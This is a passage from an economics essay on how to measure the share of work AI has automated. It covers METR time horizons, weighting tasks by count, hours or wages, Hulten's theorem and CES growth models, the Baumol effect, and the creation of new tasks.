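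METR's estimates have since reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. It put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, at 16 hours or more. METR warns in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

Even below that limit, the estimates are rough. METR gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

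In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. AI did worse on the tasks that call for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

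A horizon can't be reliably turned into a share by asking how much of the economy's work consists of tasks shorter than, say, 16 hours. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025, when horizons were about an hour, that people were still writing emails, even though most emails take much less than an hour to write.

One obstacle is that METR's horizons mostly describe software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A system with a 16-hour horizon in software might therefore manage only 10 to 24 minutes on some other tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The time physical work takes people is a poor guide to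 how hard it is for machines, so Korinek and Suh order their tasks by how much computing they require.

A conversion would also require data on how the economy's wages are spread over tasks of different lengths. In the five-task example, suppose each record takes 6 minutes to enter, each draft takes 2 hours, and the analysis is one 10-hour project. This calculation leaves out decisions and clients, where success is hard to score. AI with a one-hour horizon can do the records, which account for 15% of wages. Doubling the horizon to two hours adds drafting and raises the share to 35%. Doubling it to four hours and then to eight adds nothing, but doubling it again to sixteen adds the analysis and raises the share to 55%. These figures are generous, since they count a task as automated when AI gets it right half the time. METR notes more generally that doubling the horizon doesn't double the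 degree of automation, and that some work needs success rates of 98% or more before it is worth handing over.

A task's length depends on where the task ends. METR uses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 30 hours of record-keeping in the example cost $600 in wages however they are divided. They are short tasks if each record can be handled independently, but if each correction reveals errors in earlier records, they are one 30-hour task, which an AI with a 16-hour horizon would fail most of the time.

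A task's length also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A job that counts as two hours on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee less than half an hour. A share weighted by hours or wages adds up paid time, so it would count the employee's time.

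The same multiple of task time can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steeply beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

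The gap between test tasks and paid work may be growing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with OpenAI's data on the work its staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This makes it risky to use growth in the horizon to estimate growth in the share of work that AI can do. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the figures cover one company over a few months and involve messier work than METR's tests do.

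## Counting tasks or weighting them by hours, wages or value

Even when forecasters agree on a list of tasks and which ones AI can do, the share automated depends on how much each task counts. The table applies four common weights to the five-task example, with record-keeping (A) and drafting (B) automated.

| Weight | Weight of one task | Share with A and B automated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal count | 1 | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
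| Hours | h, the hours people spend on it | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Wage bill | w × h, the hourly wage times the hours | $1,400 ÷ $4,000 = 35% |
| Value added | w × h + k, where k is the income from the equipment and other capital used in the task | Depends on k |

Value added is what a firm has left from its sales after paying its suppliers. It goes to workers as wages and to owners as income from capital, and the five-task example includes only the wages. Suppose the owners earn another $2,000, which brings value added to $6,000. A and B account for 57% of value added if the $2,000 all comes from the computers that hold the records, but only 23% if it all comes from the rooms where staff meet clients.

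National accounts divide value added among industries, not tasks, so forecasters who want a share of value usually use wages instead. Davidson weights tasks by "economic value", but in his Open Philanthropy report he uses pay to convert shares into dollars.

Hours are the right weight for estimating how much working time AI could free. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga calculated an hours-weighted share for the United States by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by the estimated fraction of their time that each task takes. They found that workers spend 40.2% of their time on tasks that are within the reasoning ability of current AI, need no physical handling and face no professional or legal barrier. But a task passes their test even if AI only halves the time it takes, so the time freed could be as little as 20% of the total.

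Wages measure the cost of the labour that AI would replace, and value added is closer to the effect on output. A count shows only how much of a list AI has got through, which can be a poor guide to where the money is. Cai and colleagues estimated that 1.6% of work activities account for over 60% of the market value of the AI systems in use. (That is the value of the AI, not of the work, but an equal count of activities would miss the concentration either way.)

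For real AI, the share is probably higher by wages than by hours, the reverse of the five-task example. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven language models rate whether AI could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.13 for the lowest-paid fifth of US workers and 0.49 for the highest-paid fifth. Weighting by wages instead of hours counts the better-paid group more heavily, which raises the total.

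### The weight for a growth model

Growth models turn automation into extra output, and for small changes the mathematics determines which weight to use. Suppose output is a CES function of the tasks:

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each X is the amount of a task that gets done, and each a is a constant for how much the task matters. If the economy gets 1% more of task 1 and nothing else changes, output rises by s₁ percent, where

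s₁ = a₁X₁^ρ ÷ (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ)

In a competitive market, a task's price equals what one more unit of it adds to output. Multiplying that price by the amount of task 1 and dividing by the value of all output gives s₁ again, so s₁ is also task 1's share of total costs. An accountant could calculate this share without knowing ρ or any of the constants.

Now suppose AI makes each task cheaper by some fraction c (zero for the tasks it doesn't affect). The saving on task 1 is s₁ × c₁ of total costs, and the economy can use what it saves to produce more. For small changes,

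proportional gain in output ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that does not depend on the CES formula. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) states it for an economy of firms that buy from one another. If one firm becomes 1% more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by 1% times that firm's sales as a share of GDP. The theorem assumes an efficient economy in which firms take prices as given. Resources in such an economy are already in their best use, so moving them around after a small change adds almost nothing to the gain.

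For example, if a set of tasks accounts for 5% of all costs and AI makes them 30% cheaper, output rises by about 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate AI's effect on GDP.

A forecaster using a share of wages in this formula first has to multiply it by labour's share of costs, because wages are only part of costs. If labour makes up half of all costs, tasks that account for 10% of wages account for 5% of costs. Baqaee and Farhi make the same adjustment for improvements that affect only a firm's labour, where the correct weight is the firm's wage bill as a share of GDP. With this adjustment, wage-bill weights suit AI that replaces or speeds up labour.

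No such adjustment can correct a raw count. Suppose wages are the only cost in the five-task example and AI makes record-keeping 30% cheaper. The gain in output is about 15% × 30%, or 4.5%. Using the count instead would give 20% × 30%, or 6%. If an analyst then splits record-keeping into three tasks, as in the previous section, its share by count becomes three in seven and the supposed gain rises to 13%, even though rewriting the list can't make the economy more productive. *GATE* can weight its tasks equally because it defines them as abstract units that are equally important in production, which isn't true of the task statements in O*NET.

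### Large changes

Hulten's theorem gives a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small changes and less accurate for larger ones. With a 30% saving on 5% of costs, the exact gain from the CES formula is between 1.5% and 1.8% for any elasticity of substitution (σ) from 0 to 1, so the approximation error is small.

It does much worse if AI makes both record-keeping and drafting ten times cheaper. These tasks account for 35% of costs in the five-task example, again counting only wages. A 90% saving on 35% of costs suggests a gain of 31.5%. But if people and money can move freely between tasks, the CES formula gives the new cost of a unit of output, relative to the old one, as

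(0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

and output rises in proportion as this cost falls.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| σ = 0 (the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions) | 46% |
| σ = 2/3 (Davidson's best guess) | 86% |
| σ = 1 (Zeira's model) | 124% |

Even with fixed proportions, the gain is more than 31.5%, because the savings are spent at the lower costs. At higher values of σ, production also shifts toward the tasks that have become cheap. All three economies start with the same share of costs in the automated tasks, so the share alone can't determine the effect of a large change.

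To avoid this problem, a forecaster might divide the large change into many small ones and apply Hulten's theorem to each. Holding the weight at 35% throughout gives a gain of 124%, which is exact only if σ is 1. When tasks are complements, the automated tasks' share of costs shrinks as they get cheaper, so the fixed weight overstates the gain.

Baqaee and Farhi found the opposite for losses, which complements make larger than fixed weights imply. They compared Walmart with electricity production, which each have sales of about 4% of US GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that a small change in the productivity of either should have the same effect on output, but a large fall in electricity production would do much more harm than a similar fall at Walmart. When they allowed for the change in oil's share of sales during the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss of world output rose from 0.23%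 to 0.61%.

### Objections to wage weights

Pay reflects scarcity and bargaining power as well as what a task contributes. Weights in a growth model can reflect scarcity, because one more hour of a scarce skill can add more to output than one more hour of a common one. Bargaining power is a problem because Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets. Suppose $40 of the $120 an hour paid for decisions (task D) comes from managers' influence over their own pay. Without that $40, the total wage bill would be $3,600, and tasks A and B would account for 39% of it instead of 35%. However, a firm that automates decisions still saves the full $120 an hour, so actual wages are the right measure of the cost of the labour replaced.

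Leaving out unpaid work is harder to defend. Wage weights count a nursery worker's care of a child but not a parent's. If the five-task economy also contains 50 hours of unpaid care, A and B fall from 50% to 33% of all hours worked but stay at 35% of wages. GDP also leaves out most unpaid care, so wage weights are at least consistent with a forecast of GDP. Hours are better for forecasting how much human work will remain, and wage weights would need a price for the care. At $20 an hour, the share of A and B falls from 35% to 28%.

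Weighting tasks by wages also depends on which country's wages are used. Davidson converts his shares into dollars using world output, but most lists of tasks and the wages attached to them are American. The mix of jobs differs a great deal between countries. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an estimate by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) that generative AI could automate 5.5% of employment in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones.

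Local figures for jobs and pay would correct much of this, although O*NET would still describe a farmer's tasks as an American farmer does them. But even with accurate wages for the whole world, weighting by wages gives most of the weight to rich countries. If one office worker earns $60,000 a year and ten farmers elsewhere earn $2,000 each, the office job accounts for 75% of wages but only 9% of jobs. Weighting by wages is reasonable for forecasting the value of world output, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how many people's work AI could do.

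Finally, automating a badly paid task brings only a modest gain, as the low wage suggests, even if the task is indispensable. A firm that stopped keeping records might be unable to bill its clients, though record-keeping accounts for only 15% of wages. But automating record-keeping just gives the firm more cheaply what it already had.

The objection has more force when the task AI can't do earns only a small share of wages. Suppose AI takes over work that earns 95% of wages, and the other 5% goes to an indispensable task that only its present workers can do. The share automated is then 95%, but output may hardly rise. Giving that task a larger weight wouldn't solve the problem, because the size of the bottleneck depends on how the tasks combine and on whether workers can move between them. A growth model has to represent these through σ and its assumptions about how workers move.

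### Dividing a job's pay over its tasks

Wage weights also require data that official statistics don't contain. Employers pay people for a job, so the statistics record pay by occupation. Researchers therefore have to estimate what each task earns:

wage bill of a task = workers in the job × average pay × the task's share of the job

The shares within each job add up to 1. O*NET doesn't record them, so researchers often build them from its ratings of each task's frequency, importance (on a scale from 1 to 5) and relevance to the job.

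The percentage can vary widely depending on how tasks are counted or weighted, as an invented office job shows. Each day a worker takes six ten-minute phone calls and does one five-hour analysis. Workers rate the calls 3 for importance and the analysis 4. The table gives the share of the job that is automated if AI can take the calls but can't do the analysis.

| Rule for dividing the job | Share of the job credited to phone calls |
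|---|---|
| Equally | 50% |
| By importance (3 against 4) | 43% |
| By 2 to the power of importance (8 against 16) | 33% |
| By frequency (6 against 1) | 86% |
| By time (1 hour against 5) | 17% |

Published studies weight tasks in different ways. *Working with AI* (2025) raises 2 to the power of a task's importance rating, on the grounds that the five-point scale squeezes together tasks of very different importance. It then multiplies the result by the fraction of workers who call the task relevant. Mouchel and colleagues use time shares that two of them had derived from O*NET's frequency ratings. Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2024 ratings of AI exposure have been widely used, give a weight of 1 to tasks that O*NET classes as core to a job and 0.5 to supplemental tasks. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) asked a language model to estimate how much time workers spend on each task.

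Time is the best of these bases if every hour in a job is worth the same wage. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it for 876 occupations by combining how often workers do each task, taken from O*NET, with how long it takes each time. When they asked a language model for the durations, the totals exceeded the hours people work, so they asked it only which of two tasks takes longer. They then computed durations that fitted the resulting order and added up to a seven-hour working day.

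Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time weights with the core and supplemental weights, using the same ratings of which tasks are exposed to AI, and the results differed a lot. A task counts as exposed if AI could save much of the time it takes, which is a weaker condition than automation. With time weights, the exposed share of a massage therapist's job fell from 44% to 16%, because keeping records and planning treatments take much less time than giving massages. For forest and conservation workers it fell from 29% to about 4%. For actuaries it rose from 37% to 89%, because they spend most of their time on calculation and analysis, although their task list also includes negotiating contracts and testifying before public agencies.

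When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched to weighting tasks by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list. Nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs, and their replacements included actuaries, statisticians and economists. The distinction between core and supplemental tasks explained only 1.3% of the variation in the time estimates.

By contrast, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which rates jobs by how feasible it is to train AI on their tasks through trial and error, found that weighting tasks by importance made almost no difference. Its scores for occupations with and without these weights had a correlation of 0.9995. Importance weights differ little from equal weights, since a task rated 4 counts for only a third more than a task rated 3. The two findings are compatible, because weighting by time can change the results a great deal even if the choice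 between equal and importance weights hardly matters.

The time estimates are rough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked their ranking of tasks by duration with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. The researchers' estimates agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's did. This is good evidence about which tasks take longer, but not about how much longer. In 64% of occupations, the researchers also had to drop part of the language model's ranking to find a solution. Their time shares have a rank correlation of only 0.55 with Tamkin and McCrory's, so the two sets of estimates differ on many tasks even though they measure the same thing.

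These errors don't necessarily cancel out when researchers add up a whole economy. If a massage therapist and an actuary work the same hours, 41% of their combined time is exposed to AI under core and supplemental weights, and 53% under time weights. If the therapist earns $25 an hour and the actuary $60, the same switch raises the exposed share of their combined wages from 39% to 68%. The change is larger for wages because the upward correction applies to the better-paid job.

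## Weights that change as tasks are automated

Automation changes what people spend on each task, so weights measured before it may not describe the economy after it. In the five-task example, record-keeping (A) and drafting (B) start at 35% of all costs. If AI makes both ten times cheaper and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is two-thirds, Davidson's value, their combined share falls to 20%. If AI makes them ten times cheaper again, it falls to 10%.

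Base-year weights fix each task at its value in one year, such as 2020, and with them the share automated stays at 35%. Current weights are recomputed from what people spend on each task now, and with them the share is 20% and then 10%, even though AI does the same two tasks throughout. Better AI can therefore lower the share of tasks automated under current weights, and an economy could reach a 20% milestone and later fall below it.

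### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth take up more of it. When an industry's productivity grows fast, its prices fall, and if customers don't buy enough extra to make up for that, they spend less on its products in total.

The standard example is farming, whose share of both output and jobs Aghion and colleagues describe as falling toward zero. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) on American farms rose 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, which compounds to about tenfold. In private business as a whole, it rose 1.2% a year, or about 2.4-fold by 2023. If farms and other firms paid similar prices for labour and capital, the relative cost of farm products fell by about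 three-quarters. Farming's share also fell partly because people spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer.

Computers show the same effect over a shorter period. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. They take the fall as a sign that σ is below 1. The earlier rise is consistent with this, since firms may have been giving computers new tasks faster than the old ones got cheaper.

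By contrast, the British cotton industry's share of the economy grew during the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over spinning and then weaving, cloth became much cheaper, and customers at home and abroad bought much more of it. If the price of cloth halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it. Automation raises an industry's share of spending when demand responds this strongly to lower prices, and lowers it when demand responds as weakly as it does for food.

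### The size of the effect

The size of the effect follows from the previous section's formula for a task's share of costs. If every task matters equally in production, spending on a task is proportional to its quantity raised to the power ρ.

Now suppose that AI has automated half of all tasks and does 100 times as much of each as people do of each remaining task. With ρ = −0.5, spending on each automated task is 100^(−0.5), or 0.1, times spending on each of the others. The automated half accounts for

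(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 9%

of all spending. AI does 100 times the volume at a thousandth of the price, so it earns a tenth as much per task. The share automated is 50% by base-year weights and 9% by current weights.

The result depends heavily on ρ. The table gives the current share when AI has automated half of all tasks.

| How well tasks substitute for one another | AI does 10 times the volume | AI does 100 times the volume |
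|---|---|---|
| ρ = −1 (σ = 1/2) | 9% | 1% |
| ρ = −0.5 (σ = 2/3) | 24% | 9% |
| ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) | 76% | 91% |

The last row is the textile case. At the other extreme, with Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, the automated half would fall below 0.5% of spending at only ten times the volume.

The gap between the two measures also changes as automation proceeds. With ρ at −0.5 and AI doing 100 times the volume, the shares compare as follows:

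| Base-year weights | Current weights |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 71% | 20% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

A forecaster who dated the start of takeoff to 20% automation by current weights would be dating it to when AI could do 71% of tasks by Davidson's kind of weights. The end of takeoff would not move, so takeoff would look much shorter.

Some people prefer current weights for this reason. In *parrotrobot's shortform*, the forum user parrotrobot discusses OpenAI's definition of advanced AI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of England once worked in farming, so by the weights of that time farm machines would come close to meeting the definition. parrotrobot calls this absurd and proposes requiring that AI still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy has adjusted, with more than half of GDP going to AI.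 In a simple model, according to parrotrobot, that means AI doing more than half of the tasks. This is right if σ is 1, but the test is much harder to pass if tasks are complements. In the example above, AI would have to do 91% of tasks to earn half of all spending.

### Steady automation with a stable capital share

The Baumol effect also helps with the puzzle that Zeira's model left, which was that more than a century of automation hadn't raised capital's share of income much. In the version by Aghion and colleagues, capital does all the automated tasks and nothing else, so capital's share of income is the share of tasks automated by current weights. If β is the fraction of tasks automated, K is capital and L is labour, then

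capital's income ÷ labour's income = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K ÷ L)^ρ

The first part grows as more tasks are automated. When ρ is negative, the second part shrinks as capital becomes more plentiful, because the automated tasks get cheaper. Capital's share stays constant if the two changes offset each other. With ρ at −0.5, a capital share of one-third requires four units of capital per unit of labour when half of tasks are automated. When 90% are automated, it requires 2,916 units, or 729 times as much.

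Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy that starts with no automation and then automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The fraction of tasks automated approaches 100%, but capital's share of income levels off at about one-third, so workers still earn about two-thirds of all income from a shrinking fraction of tasks. Capital's share levels off because the share of spending on the tasks automated earliest keeps falling, which offsets the gains from newly automated tasks.

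This result requires strong assumptions. Automation has to be the only kind of technological progress, and it can't be too fast relative to investment, or capital's share would approach 100%. When Aghion and colleagues added other technological progress of 2% a year and set the pace of automation to keep capital's share constant, economic growth accelerated. A flat share by current weights can therefore accompany either steady or accelerating growth.

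### Past automation and weak links

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that each industry had needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. They then had it rate how far firms had automated each task in each decade, with percentages for partly automated tasks, and averaged the ratings. Their figures for US private business show how far a count can move away from a share of income:

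| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated, by count | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

Automation, measured by the number of tasks, more than doubled, while capital's share hardly changed until after 2000. This fits the account by Aghion and colleagues, except that machines also improved a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's productivity at its tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs.

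They then asked what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never automated any more tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, because the same third of tasks would have kept getting cheaper. At least 87% of total factor productivity growth would have disappeared, because the tasks that people still did, the weak links, would have limited total output.

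The 87% is highly uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without automation. If ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave a month before this version of the paper, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

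The answer also depends on what counts as automation's contribution. When automation is gradual, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Jones and Tonetti point out that automation's contribution is therefore zero if only the switch counts. It is large only if it includes the machine's later improvement.

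They also expect weak links to limit the gains from AI. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and AI did an infinite amount of it, output would rise by less than 20% with σ at 0.3, assuming nothing else changed. It would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75. The results of their simulations, in which automation spreads and speeds up research, vary just as widely. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

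*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) warned against inferring from slow growth that little has changed, since an industry's share of output can shrink because its products have become so abundant. A low current share for AI could likewise mean either that AI does very little or that it does an enormous amount very cheaply.

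### Fixed and chained indexes

Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure inflation. A fixed price index follows the cost of the same basket of goods year after year. This makes the years easy to compare, but the basket gradually stops resembling what people buy. A chained index updates the basket regularly and multiplies the successive price changes together.

Base-year weights work like the fixed basket. If the base year is 2020, checking an invoice is weighted by what a clerk earned for it then, even if software now does it for almost nothing. Current weights are not quite equivalent to a chained index, because they revalue every automated task each year instead of linking one year's changes to the next.

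A true chained share would count each task once, at its weight when people stopped doing it. Suppose AI takes over record-keeping in the five-task example. Record-keeping earns 15% of wages, so people still do 85% of the work. By the time AI takes over drafting, drafters' pay has risen and they earn 30% of the remaining wages. People are then left with 85% × 70%, or 59.5%, of the work, so the chained share automated is 40.5%, compared with 35% by base-year weights.

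The chained share doesn't fall when AI gets cheaper, and it reaches 100% when AI takes over the last task. However, it depends on the order in which tasks are automated, so two economies that had automated the same tasks could have different shares.

Jones and Tonetti's automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It is a chained measure with equal weights. The rate averaged 1.7% a year after 1950, which reduced the share of tasks left to people from 67% to 19%.

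### Davidson's 2020 weights

Davidson fixes his weights at 2020 values, so the share of tasks that AI can perform depends on what AI can do and not on how cheap it has become. This lets his model determine the share from effective compute alone. With current weights, the same AI's share would also depend on how many copies were running and how much they earned.

Fixed weights also give takeoff a single endpoint. AI reaches 100% when it can do every task on the 2020 list. Tasks invented later have no weight, so they don't change that endpoint.

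In an online discussion of the report, Davidson described how the Baumol effect works in his model. Once AI automates a task, its output rises and its importance to production falls. His Open Philanthropy report makes the same point about the $10 trillion a year that AI could add to GDP at the 20% mark. The fraction of GDP paid for the automated tasks would later shrink, but the added GDP would remain. AI companies' revenue could therefore be a poor guide to when takeoff starts. In the example with 100 times the volume, they would receive only about 2% of spending after AI had automated 20% of tasks.

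The 2020 weights don't reflect how valuable the remaining tasks become. By those weights, going from 90% to 100% automation is half as big a step as going from 20% to 40%. But in the same example, people doing the last 10% of tasks would receive 53% of all spending, while the tasks that AI took over between 20% and 40% would account for only about 11%.

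## New tasks that appear as old ones are automated

If the economy keeps adding tasks, AI could automate every task on a list fixed in 2020 while people still did newer tasks that aren't on it. A forecaster who keeps the 2020 list would count this as 100% automation, while one who adds the new tasks would count it as less.

Suppose AI has taken over record-keeping (A) and drafting (B) in the five-task example. The firm now needs someone to check what the AI produces. This new task, F, takes 20 hours at $40 an hour and adds $800 to the $4,000 wage bill.

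| Weight | Share of the old list (A to E) | Share with F added | Share with F added and A dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| Hours | 50% | 42% | 22% |
| Wages | 35% | 29% | 19% |

Adding F lowers AI's share by wages from 35% to 29% ($1,400 of $4,800), even though AI does the same work. In the last column, record-keeping has disappeared, perhaps because clients' computers now exchange the figures directly. AI's share falls to 19%, just below the 20% at which Davidson's takeoff starts, although the AI is no less capable. These figures use the old wages for A and B. The lower prices that follow automation would shrink the shares further.

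If AI later learns to check its own output, its wage-weighted share of the list with F added rises to 46%, while its share of the old list stays at 35%. The share of the old list doesn't change when new human work appears or when that work is later automated.

Analysts could also disagree about whether F is new. The clerk and the drafter presumably checked their own work, so an analyst could treat F as the part of A and B that people still do. AI would then have replaced only $600 of the $1,400, or 15% of the old wage bill.

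### The race between automation and new tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model from the first section, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, and machines do those up to I. The share automated is the length of the machines' part of the line:

share automated = I − (N − 1)

A numerical example shows how the share moves:

1. At the start, N is 1 and I is 0.3. The line runs from 0 to 1, and machines do 30% of tasks.
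2. Inventors automate another fifth of the tasks. I rises to 0.5, and the share rises to 50%.
3. New tasks arrive at the top of the line and push N up to 1.2, while the oldest tasks drop off the bottom. The line now runs from 0.2 to 1.2. Machines do the part from 0.2 to 0.5, so the share is back at 30%.

The model assumes that people have their greatest advantage over machines in the newest tasks, so people do each new task at first. If I and N both rise by 0.2 every decade, the automated share of current tasks stays constant, while the automated share of the original list rises to 100%.

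| Decades passed | Tasks on the line | Machines do tasks up to | Share of current tasks | Share of the original list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.7 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.9 | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 1.1 | 30% | 100% |

After four decades machines can do everything on the original list, but people still do 70% of the tasks that exist.

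The formula does not guarantee that N keeps up with I. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the published version of their 2016 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore let inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. Automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, because displaced workers need other work. Inventors then gain less by replacing workers and more by finding new uses for them, so a burst of automation tends to correct itself.

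In this model, the share of tasks automated can stay stable only if the long-run cost of renting capital isn't too low relative to wages. If it is too low, inventors keep automating until machines do every task.

In later work with Kong and Restrepo, Acemoglu treats the creation of new tasks as a separate type of technological change. Creating new tasks affects productivity, labour demand and the division of income differently from automation. A single figure for the share automated combines the two, so a constant share could mean that neither is happening or that both are happening fast.

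### New job titles since 1940

New tasks are difficult to measure directly, so *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looks for new job titles instead. US Census Bureau employees use an index of about 35,000 titles to classify the jobs people write on their census forms. When they keep seeing a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The index gained "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

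Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index, first with software and then by hand, and discarded titles that were only new wordings of old ones. For example, they didn't count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed. They estimated that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

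The 60% is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 60% of the titles within an occupation are new, then 60% of its jobs are new too. Individual records from the 1940 census allow a partial check, and in them occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers, but less than proportionately.

A new job title shows that enough people were doing a specialised kind of work for census staff to notice, but the tasks themselves may not be new. Restaurants had people who chose and served wine long before 2010, and a solar electrician does much of what other electricians do. Autor and colleagues say that new work often means new expertise within an existing activity, or a niche that has grown, as with nail care. So it doesn't follow that 60% of tasks in 2018 were new.

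Titles can also miss new tasks. An accountant in 2018 had the same title as one in 1940 but worked with spreadsheets and databases that no accountant had then. The index also can't show which tasks have disappeared, because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the index roughly indicates how fast N rises but doesn't measure I.

Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines did 81% of tasks by 2023 leaves out tasks that appeared after 1950. If people do most of those, machines do less than 81% of today's tasks.

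### Technologies that create work and technologies that replace it

Autor and colleagues also asked where new job titles come from. They distinguished augmentation, which improves or extends what an occupation produces, from automation, which replaces the work that goes into producing it. They compared the text of US patents issued since 1920 with each occupation's job titles and with descriptions of its tasks. They counted a patent as augmenting if it resembled the titles and as automating if it resembled the tasks. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails was augmenting for beauty workers, and a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine was automating for mail handlers.

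A patent can both automate and augment work, often for different people. Patents from the 2010s that augmented the work of computer scientists tended to automate the work of technicians and clerks. Occupations more exposed to automation patents also tended to be more exposed to augmentation patents, with a correlation of 0.74 between 1980 and 2018.

Despite this overlap, 10% more augmenting patents in a decade predicted about 2% more new titles, while automating patents made no reliable difference over the whole period. New titles also appeared faster where demand for an occupation's services grew, and more slowly where imports from China reduced it.

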